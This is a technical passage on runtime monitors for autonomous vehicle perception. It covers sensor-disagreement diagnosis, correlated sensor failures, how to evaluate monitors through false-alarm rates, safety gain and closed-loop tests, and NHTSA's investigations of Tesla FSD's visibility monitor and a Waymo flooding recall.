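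The learned method trains a graph neural network on labeled examples to predict each failure from the test results. The researchers also tried two simple rules. One marks every failure linked to a failed test as present, while the other marks only the linked failures of the less trusted module, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera.

| Method | Correct identification | Detection of wrong outputs | Detection of failing modules |
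|---|---|---|---|
| Mark all linked failures | 84.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Mark the less trusted module | 92.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 88.5% | 64.8% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 89.1% | 64.2% |

The factor graph identifies failures best, but its lead over the trust ranking is small. The test set had 165 snapshots with 16 possible failures each, so the difference is 24 of 2,640 judgments. The figures also count possible failures that the method correctly judged absent. Antonante and colleagues report a recall of 67% for the factor graph, so it missed about a third of the failures.

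The sophisticated methods have no advantage when the goal is only to detect a failure, because the car can raise an alarm and slow down whenever any test fails.

The number of simultaneous failures that the deterministic method is guaranteed to identify correctly in the Apollo graph depends on how reliable the tests are. If every test fails whenever one of its linked failures is present, the guarantee covers up to five. If a test can pass when all its linked failures occur together, for example because both sensors miss the same obstacle, it covers up to three. If a test can pass despite a single failure, there is no guarantee. Tests of this last type are the easiest to build, and the experiment used the deterministic method under the assumption that its tests were of this type.

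### Using time as a tie-breaker

When two sensors disagree and no third one covers the scene, their recent measurements may show which is wrong. A truck cannot move 25 m in a twentieth of a second, so if the camera's estimate of its position jumps that far while the radar's changes smoothly, the camera is probably wrong.

In addition to the lidar grid, Buerkle and colleagues use a check based on motion. It predicts each object's next position from its measured speed and heading, and raises an alarm if the new position is too far off. It also raises one if the implied acceleration exceeds 7 m/s² or the object seems to turn impossibly fast. For a sudden speed error, the smallest one the acceleration limit can catch is about

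$$a_{max}\,\delta t + \sqrt{2}\,\Delta v$$

With 0.1 seconds between measurements and a speed uncertainty Δ*v* of 1 m/s, this is 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1 m/s.

Consistent with this calculation, the check reliably caught brief speed errors above 2 m/s in simulation. It caught constant speed errors only above 6 m/s, because a constant error implies no acceleration. That falls short of the researchers' target of 3 m/s, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. The motion check can't catch a constant position error, although the lidar grid can.

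In one case from the Apollo experiment, a monitor with a longer memory would have done better. A deer crossed the road ahead of the car, and only the radar detected it. The camera–radar test failed, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Both the lidar and the camera missed it, so the test comparing them passed, and the alarm ended while the deer was still in the road. It resumed when the deer came back into radar view. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that an obstacle has probably not disappeared when it leaves a sensor's view. They repeated the scenario ten times in varying light and weather. The first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

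A car can also move in a way that helps locate the fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make those predictions easier to tell apart. For example, if a car shifts 1 m sideways, a truck 80 m ahead appears to move 0.72 degrees, while one 105 m ahead appears to move 0.55 degrees. The camera can measure this angle even if its distance estimate is wrong.

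### When sensors fail together

If two sensors each miss 1 object in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both. With a miss rate *p* and a shared fraction *β*, the probability that both miss an object is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^2$$

For *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.00008, or about 1 in 1,000. This modest overlap makes the combination about ten times as likely to miss an object as it would be if the sensors failed independently. A third sensor affected by the same cause would barely help. Comparing the sensors would also raise no alarm for these objects, because neither sensor detects them.

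Data from Cao and colleagues show how far real detectors are from missing objects independently. The table compares the share of objects that both detectors missed with the share expected from their individual miss rates if the misses were independent.

| Distance | Both detectors missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.6% |
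| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 31.2% | 21.3% |

These percentages overstate a car's real miss rates, since the researchers counted every labeled object and required a fairly close match. Over all distances, the lidar detector also missed 58% of the objects the camera detector missed, so comparing the two could reveal at most 42% of the camera's misses. Within 10 m, it could reveal up to 72%.

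Radar is a natural addition to a camera because it depends less on light and weather, but the two can share other weaknesses. *Horizon3D* (2026) notes that beyond 100 m, radar returns are sparse and objects look small in the camera image. Sensors can also share a clock, a power supply or a mounting bracket, and their perception networks may have been trained on the same recordings.

Fusion can also make a system depend heavily on one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted one sensor at a time in five systems that combine a camera with radar. In one depth estimator, the mildest vertical motion blur in the camera image raised the average error by 251%, while radar distances that were off by 200% raised it by only 13%. In the two object detectors, removing 70% of the radar points hardly changed accuracy.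 The severity of camera and radar corruption can't be directly compared, but the design of these systems supports the finding that they depend more on the camera, since they rely mainly on dense camera features and discard many radar points that don't match an object in the image.

Comparing the camera with the fused output is a weak test because a camera error may appear in both. A monitor should instead compare the sensors' outputs before fusion. Zhou and colleagues also recommend checking consistency between sensors and estimating each sensor's reliability separately.

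Engineers need recordings of many faults to test whether a monitor identifies the faulty sensor. According to Possenti and colleagues, public datasets contain mostly bad weather and few hardware, calibration or software faults, and studies rarely combine several faults. They offer a toolkit that adds artificial faults to recorded data. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, offers four levels of severity, and labels every affected frame. The routines imitate the symptoms of a fault in the data, so they can only approximate a broken sensor. The researchers show examples of the altered data but do not use them to compare monitors.

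### Disagreement between healthy sensors

Sensors often disagree when nothing is wrong with them, so a car that stopped at every disagreement could hardly drive. In Cao and colleagues' data, 31% of all objects were found by only one of the two detectors, and even within 10 m, 24% were.

Glass is a common cause of disagreement between sensors. Lidar pulses can pass through a glass wall and measure the distance to the room behind it, while a camera may show the frame or a reflection. Spray behind a truck can return enough laser pulses to look like an obstacle in the lidar data, although the camera shows an open road. *Horizon3D* reports that signs above the road rarely return radar. A sign may therefore appear only in the camera image. Sensors also have different fields of view, and a higher one may see over a parked car that blocks a lower one's view.

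Calibration drift, in which a sensor slowly turns on its mount, lies between ordinary disagreement and a fault. A rotation of 1 degree shifts objects sideways by 0.9 m at 50 m and by 1.7 m at 100 m. Drift shifts all objects in the same direction, and the shift grows with distance, whereas a detector error usually affects individual objects. A monitor can recognize drift by this pattern and request recalibration before the mismatch becomes dangerous.

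A monitor can tolerate ordinary disagreement by comparing only areas that both sensors cover and by requiring a mismatch to persist, though this delays detection further. It can also learn where to expect disagreement. Cao and colleagues build a map that predicts how reliable the camera and the lidar are at each location, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They use the map to improve fusion, but a monitor could use it to give more weight to a missing object where both sensors normally succeed.

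### The case for cameras alone

In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars, and it now relies on cameras for automated driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has asked which sensor's reading a car should use when radar and camera disagree. He argues that conflicting sensors add ambiguity and therefore risk, so engineers should focus on improving vision.

Buerkle and colleagues warn that when a car has several perception channels, the worst one often determines how the whole system behaves. A radar that mistakes a bridge for a stopped vehicle can make a car brake unnecessarily, even if the camera image is clear. *TRIM* (2026) points out that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective. Zhou and colleagues tested fusion systems and found that a second sensor does little to protect a car whose software relies mostly on the first.

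Disagreement between sensors is itself a warning, and removing the radar doesn't make the camera's estimate more accurate. In the deer scenario, the camera and lidar both failed to detect the deer, so without radar the car would have had no alarm. A car can, without determining which sensor is right, slow down based on the shorter of two distances, though this causes some needless braking.

Musk asks which sensor to believe, and that is hard to determine with only two. This is a reasonable objection to software that has to choose one sensor and continue at full speed, but a weaker one to a monitor that triggers cautious behavior when the sensors disagree. Whether the extra warnings justify the extra false alarms depends on how often each occurs on real roads, which the simulated and recorded tests above cannot establish.

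A camera-only car can still compare overlapping camera views and successive frames. Zhang tested attack detection with three cameras and no lidar. But fog, darkness and low sun can affect several cameras at once, and the networks that process their images may share the same training data. The car must then detect from the images themselves that visibility is too poor. US regulators are investigating the ability of Tesla's vehicles to do this.

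## Measuring whether a monitor makes the robot safer

The car in the fog could base its alarm on low confidence, an unfamiliar image, a predicted error or a disagreement between sensors. To choose among these signals, engineers have to measure how much safer each one makes the car. Most published comparisons instead measure how well a monitor's scores separate bad inputs from good ones. A monitor can separate them almost perfectly and still not make the car any safer, for example if every alarm comes a second too late.

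### What a ROC curve leaves out

Suppose engineers know which inputs in a test set cause a perception fault. At a given alarm threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of faults that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of fault-free inputs that do. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen fault scores higher than a randomly chosen fault-free input:

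$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{fault}} > s_{\text{ok}})$$

If two faults score 0.9 and 0.6 and three fault-free inputs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the fault scores higher in five of the six pairs of a fault and a fault-free input, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

The AUROC lets researchers compare monitors without choosing a threshold. But a robot needs one, and even an AUROC of 1 guarantees only that a good threshold exists. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested two monitors on networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They set each threshold so that 5% of familiar images triggered an alarm, then kept it fixed for three sets of unfamiliar images.

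| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC / missed | SNGP: AUROC / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 99.1% / 4.3% | 97.4% / 14.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 97.9% / 11.4% | 99.1% / 5.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.9% / 50.9% | 99.1% / 5.0% |

ODIN, which uses an adjusted softmax confidence, has an AUROC of 90% on house numbers but misses half of them. Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images. A robot can't do this because nobody can predict what kind of unfamiliar image it will see next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose plotting both error rates against the threshold, which shows how much they change when the threshold is slightly wrong.

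The test also has to label the network's errors, rather than unfamiliar images, as faults. Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses the network's errors on familiar ones.

A high AUROC can even be an artifact of how the test was run. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms. All 262 failed attempts ran until the time limit, while successful ones ended earlier, so a score that only counted elapsed time reached an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC of a real monitor, which counts how long the arm has gone without moving much, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when measured on only the early part of each attempt. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing normal and abnormal runs at the same time step.

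### One fault in 100 hours

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common faults are, but the probability that an alarm signals a real fault does. Suppose engineers divide a car's driving into one-minute episodes, and a perception fault occurs in 1 of every 6,000, or once per 100 hours. A monitor catches 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the fault-free episodes. Its AUROC is 0.97 if the ROC curve consists of straight lines from (0, 0) to this operating point and from there to (1, 1).

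In 100 hours, the monitor raises 0.95 correct alarms on average and 0.01 × 5,999, or about 60, false ones. With *π* for the share of episodes that contain a fault, *d* for the share of faults caught and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 59.99} \approx 1.6\%$$

The monitor silently misses one fault per 2,000 hours. If half of the test episodes contained faults, 99% of the alarms would be real, even with the same monitor and ROC curve. For half of the alarms to be real on the road, the designer would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 6,300 fault-free episodes without catching fewer faults.

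*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting false alarms per operating hour, along with precision (the share of alarms that are real) at the fault frequency expected in use. A monitor with a precision of 1.6% can still be useful, depending on how the car responds to an alarm. Sixty false alarms in 100 hours may be acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator for a few seconds each time, but not if it stops on the highway.

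### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To include these consequences, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define two totals for each input *x*. The safety return $R^S$ adds up how safe the robot is from that moment on, and the mission return $R^M$ adds up its progress on its task. The researchers compare the perception network alone (*f*), the network with its monitor (*f*, *m*) and an ideal network without errors (*f*\*). Averaged over the inputs expected in operation, the three measures are

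$$\text{Safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\right]$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\right]$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\right]$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes. It can be negative if the fallback causes more harm than it prevents. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains with the monitor in place, so safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. Availability cost is the progress the robot loses because of the monitor.

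The returns can also reflect how severe each error is. A ROC curve counts every missed fault equally, but Guerin and colleagues note that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30 is worse than mistaking a limit of 30 for one of 20. If two monitors each miss 5 of 100 errors, but only one monitor's misses all involve stop signs, the two have the same true-positive rate but different residual hazards. Engineers have to set the severity weights, preferably from a hazard analysis, and the results depend on that choice.

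A simpler version treats each of *n* test images as a separate case and gives all errors equal weight:

$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}, \quad \text{Residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \quad \text{Availability cost} = \frac{\text{correct and rejected}}{n}$$

When the monitor in the example above is applied to episodes instead of images, it has a safety gain of 0.00016, a residual hazard of 0.000008 and an availability cost of 0.01.

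### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues reported the simple version for their runway detector in April 2026. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, under a strict standard that counts a somewhat misplaced box around the runway as an error. The table compares the ODD monitor, the OOD monitor based on image properties, and the OMS monitor based on the network's internal features.

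| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The network got 0.202 of all images wrong, and the three monitors together rejected about half of these (0.097). They also needlessly rejected 0.311 of all images, which is 39% of those the network got right. When the monitors are applied in sequence, the ODD monitor contributes 0.046 of the safety gain, the OOD monitor 0.028 and the OMS monitor 0.023. Used alone, the OMS monitor rejects only 1.7 images the network got right for every one the network got wrong, compared with 3.5 for the ODD monitor and 3.7 for the OOD monitor.

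The three monitors combined are slightly better than a random alarm. Together they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would give a safety gain of 0.082 and an availability cost of 0.326. Only the OMS monitor is clearly better than chance, with almost twice the safety gain of a random alarm that rejects as many images.

The separate safety gains add up to 0.127. The combined monitors achieve about three-quarters of that sum, close to the 0.102 expected if each monitor caught errors independently.

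How much the ODD monitor reduces availability depends heavily on the test images. Many show the runway from positions outside the approach path the system was designed for, where an aircraft on a normal approach would rarely be. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

Each of the three measures means little on its own. On images with medium defocus blur, the OOD monitor had a residual hazard of zero because it rejected every image, which is also why its safety gain of 0.421 and availability cost of 0.579 add up to 1.

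### Counting frames, events and missions

A video of a single fault can contain hundreds of frames, and the share of bad frames that a monitor flags is a poor measure of whether it would have prevented the crash. Suppose each fault lasts six seconds and the car must react within 2.2 seconds of its start. Monitor A flags the second half of every fault. Monitor B flags every frame of half the faults and misses the other half. Both flag 50% of the bad frames. But A detects every fault three seconds after it starts, which is too late, so all of them count as silent failures, while B prevents half of the crashes.

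False alarms need a similar rule. An alarm that lasts 100 consecutive frames slows the car only once, so engineers should merge alarms that occur close together and report how they merged them.

Passengers and operators care about the whole trip. If 1% of fault-free minutes contain a false alarm and the minutes are independent, about 45% of fault-free one-hour trips have at least one. An operator whose remote staff must respond to every alarm can plan with the per-trip rate, but not with a per-frame false-positive rate.

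Timing can be measured from either end. If $s_t$ is the score at time *t* and $\eta_t$ the threshold, the alarm time in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) is

$$t_{\text{alarm}} = \min\{t : s_t \ge \eta_t\}$$

Detection delay is $t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{fault}}$, where $t_{\text{fault}}$ is the moment the perception error exceeds its bound. Warning time is $t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$, where $t_{\text{last}}$ is the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent harm. A negative warning time means the alarm came too late for the fallback to prevent harm, which counts as a silent failure.

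The share of faults with a positive warning time is more informative than the average delay, which can hide such failures. If nine alarms come after 0.5 seconds and a tenth after 10 seconds, the average delay is 1.45 seconds, which is below 2.2, yet one fault in ten leads to a crash.

The deadline for the alarm depends on the fallback as well as the fault. If the car in the fog brakes at 6 m/s², the alarm has to come within 2.2 seconds. At 3 m/s², stopping takes 96 m of the 100 m to the truck, so the alarm has to come within 0.2 seconds.

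### Letting the fallback run

Recorded data cannot show what would have happened if the robot had reacted to the monitor's alarm. In a closed-loop test, the robot does react, and its reaction affects the rest of the test. Ferreira and colleagues report that Haq and colleagues found safety violations in simulation that tests on recorded data had not revealed.

Guerin and colleagues scored one monitor both ways. In their simulation, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the contrast of the camera image and looks for detections that appear too suddenly. Any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

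| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors when scored frame by frame, with few false alarms. In closed-loop driving, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the simulated car for the rest of the run, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame removed much of the driving time. A car that could resume driving would lose less time. The safety result is also uncertain because there were only eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. That is compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

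In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers counted the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when they judged the zone the drone finally chose. False alarms reduced safety directly because the monitor sometimes rejected good zones, and if none remained, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was.

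A simulator can also replay the same moment with different responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the complete state of the simulation every few steps and restarted it many times from each saved point. They called a point recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot succeeded at least half the time from there. Of 66 failed attempts by one robot policy, 14 had a recoverable point when the robot simply carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, may release the object and pulls back. In the other 32 attempts, neither response met this standard at any saved point, no matter how early an alarm came.

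The same recovery script made results worse for a deliberately weakened policy, reducing the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. An alarm's value therefore depends on its fallback, so engineers cannot measure it from the alarm alone.

An evaluation also needs to compare how often alarms come too late with how often random alarms would. With the first policy, most real alarms came after the last point from which the robot could recover, but an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

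A better detector may not help if the fallback is inadequate. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines 30 simulated drives that failed despite a monitor. The fallback started in all 30 but was insufficient, and detection was late or missing in only nine. Earlier alarms might have prevented some of those nine failures, but the other 21 drives needed a more capable fallback.

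### How many false alarms are worth one rescue?

Let *B* be the harm that the fallback prevents when the monitor catches a fault, and *C* the cost of a needless fallback. The monitor is worth having if $\pi d B > (1-\pi) f C$. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is then

$$f^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{dB}{C}$$

For the monitor with one fault per 100 hours, *B* must be at least 63 times *C*. It easily is if the fault would cause a crash and the fallback is a brief slowdown. But if the fallback is to stop in the lane, another car may sometimes hit the stopped car from behind. If more than one in 63 needless stops led to an equally bad crash, the monitor would cause more harm than it prevents, even though it catches 95% of the faults.

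Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this limit for robot arms that stop and start over after an alarm. They counted only time and resets as costs:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}$$

*p* is the share of attempts that fail, and *c* is the cost of one time step. Stopping a failed attempt at the average alarm time $t_d$ instead of its natural end $T_f$ saves the time in between. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. Δ is the cost of the reset minus the time saved by stopping early, and $C_{\text{never}}$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start.

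In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that watches for a lack of movement caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came on average at step 133 of 220, so each saved little time. Its false-alarm rate was 7.3%, above the acceptable rate of 1.0%, and the robot would have finished its tasks in less time without it.

Across all tests, monitors were clearly better than their references in 61 of 75 comparisons on five common measures of detection and timing. But when the researchers compared 15 combinations of monitor and test with never intervening, none clearly lowered the cost.

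This result is not a reason to leave monitors out of cars. The simulated failures only wasted time, and a reset took as long as ten typical successful attempts, so the robot had little to gain from an alarm. Where the robot failed more often, one monitor reduced the average time in three of six tests. The same alarms did much less harm when they triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset.

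The tests also show that a monitor's actual false-alarm rate can far exceed its target, so it needs to be measured. One monitor's threshold was set for 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate reached 26.5% on held-out tasks. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise calls for setting thresholds on separate data, then measuring false alarms, misses and usable warning time again.

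### How many faults a test needs

A monitor that catches every fault in a small test may still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is *q*, the probability that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *q*, engineers need enough faults to push this probability below 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

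| Miss rate to rule out | Faults caught without a miss | Driving time at one fault per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 hours |

If the monitor misses one fault, the first requirement rises from 59 faults to 93. The monitor also needs a considerably lower miss rate than the claim allows to pass reliably. Even with a true miss rate of 1%, it has only a 55% chance of catching 59 faults in a row.

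These numbers refer to independent faults, not frames. If each of the 59 faults lasts 30 frames, the test contains 1,770 bad frames. An engineer who treats them as independent would claim a miss rate below 0.2%. But frames from one fault are nearly identical. With *m* frames per fault and a correlation *ρ* between them, the effective number of frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

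For *ρ* = 0.9, the 1,770 frames are worth about 65 independent ones, barely more than the number of faults.

Whole episodes can also resemble each other. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues first estimated that one monitor added between 0.03 and 0.14 resets per completed task. But their test consisted of many variations on only ten basic tasks. When they accounted for the similarity between variations of the same task, the upper limit doubled to 0.28.

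False alarms are much easier to count than silent failures. After 100 hours, the monitor in the example has raised about 60 false alarms, enough to estimate their rate to within about 25%. A silent failure triggers no alarm, so engineers have to record the sensor data and label it afterward, as Ferreira and colleagues note. At one silent failure per 2,000 hours, engineers would have to check an average of 2,000 hours of recordings to find one.

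### Do injected faults stand in for real ones?

Waiting for thousands of real faults takes too long, so engineers usually create artificial ones by adding fog or noise to images, or by switching off a simulated sensor. They then know when the disturbance began and can replay the same scene without it. The results apply to real faults only if the network and the monitor respond to them in the same way as to artificial ones.

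Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the first half of this assumption. They took many networks trained on the same dataset to label every pixel of a street image, and measured their accuracy on images with 15 artificial corruptions and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the two accuracies would mean that accuracy on the artificially corrupted images predicts accuracy on the real ones exactly, up to a fixed scale.

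| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between networks' results in artificial fog and in real fog, so the artificial results account for about 12% of the differences between networks in real fog. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicts those differences better. Their conclusion that researchers do not need to collect real images of bad conditions is based on the average and does not hold for fog. Dario and colleagues took their fog from the same family of corruptions, so their foggy-runway results may not carry over to real fog.

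Even a high correlation shows only which networks cope better than others, not how often any of them fails. The study also did not test monitors, and artificial corruptions may leave regular patterns in the image that a monitor can detect easily and that real fog lacks. The monitor would then catch nearly all injected faults but far fewer real ones.

Engineers also choose the proportions of the faults they inject. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of faults from fog, 2% from dead pixels and 20% from glare. In a test with equal numbers of each, it misses 8% overall. If glare causes 80% of the faults on the road and the other two cause 10% each, it misses about 16%. Injection tests can measure the miss rate for each kind of fault, but the frequencies have to come from robots in operation.

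## Silent failures and false alarms on public roads

Much of the public record of perception failures in operation comes from cars. US manufacturers must report every safety recall and certain crashes that happen while driver assistance is on. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects these reports and investigates suspected defects.

### Tesla's visibility alarm

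Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes by itself, but the driver, who is the fallback, must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar in 2021, it added a runtime monitor that NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. The monitor is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after four cars crashed in poor visibility with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of such conditions. One of the cars, a 2021 Model Y according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, hit and killed a pedestrian. Another crash reportedly caused an injury.

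In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and includes newer model years. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency announced in its opening notice for this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that it would also examine six recent incidents that may be related.

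In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect that common conditions such as glare had impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the perception system and its monitor failed together. A shared cause is plausible if both depend on the same cameras, but NHTSA has not established one.

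Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning could still have come too late to prevent the crash, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

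According to NHTSA's closing notice for the first stage, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting" on an April 2025 earnings call and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes in the cameras' view. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve contrast that processing would discard, but it couldn't restore detail where the sun has saturated the sensor or fog has scattered the light. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars that can use the feature.

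There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to underreporting during parts of the period under investigation.

### How early did the warning come?

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 groups of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) divides the detection delay into steps. For each visibility condition that makes FSD hand over control, Tesla has to state:

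- the time from when the obstruction comes into view until the system recognizes it
- the time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from first detection to any alert
- the time from the alert to disengagement, and whether the car brakes or steers at or before that point

For each crash, NHTSA also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

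The separate steps matter because even a fast monitor can leave the driver too little time to react. The car that met fog 100 m from a stopped truck had to start braking within 2.2 seconds. If its system took 1.2 seconds to recognize the fog and 0.5 seconds to issue an alert, the driver would have 0.5 seconds left, less than even an attentive driver usually needs.

A driver may also fail to notice an alert that arrives in time. In a 2024 update, Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a driver who isn't looking at the screen could easily miss it. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers. NHTSA also suspects that drivers in the nine crashes did not know FSD had met conditions it could not handle. It has asked Tesla to assess the accuracy of its public statements, including a post claiming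 that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions.

In other questions, NHTSA requests the evidence needed to evaluate the monitor. Tesla has to provide the alarm thresholds and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA also asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla had relaxed them because it believed glare was no longer a problem, a car whose cameras were still impaired by glare would give fewer warnings than before.

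Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer, although it could request an extension and ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential. The investigation was apparently still open in late October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in the present tense.

### What failed in the robotaxi recalls

Robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the car itself has to respond to poor perception. Waymo and Zoox, two US robotaxi operators, filed recalls in 2026 over flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and smoke. The standard recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, and the companies left it blank in all three cases. The descriptions of the events and remedies still allow some conclusions about which component failed.

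The clearest case occurred on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the general defect the same way, saying that on faster roads the car may slow down but not stop.

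Perception therefore gave the car the information it needed, and the planner responded with too weak a fallback. Waymo did not disclose how deep the car judged the water to be, so an error in perception may still have contributed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes the car less likely to encounter floodwater on those roads but doesn't change how it responds. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

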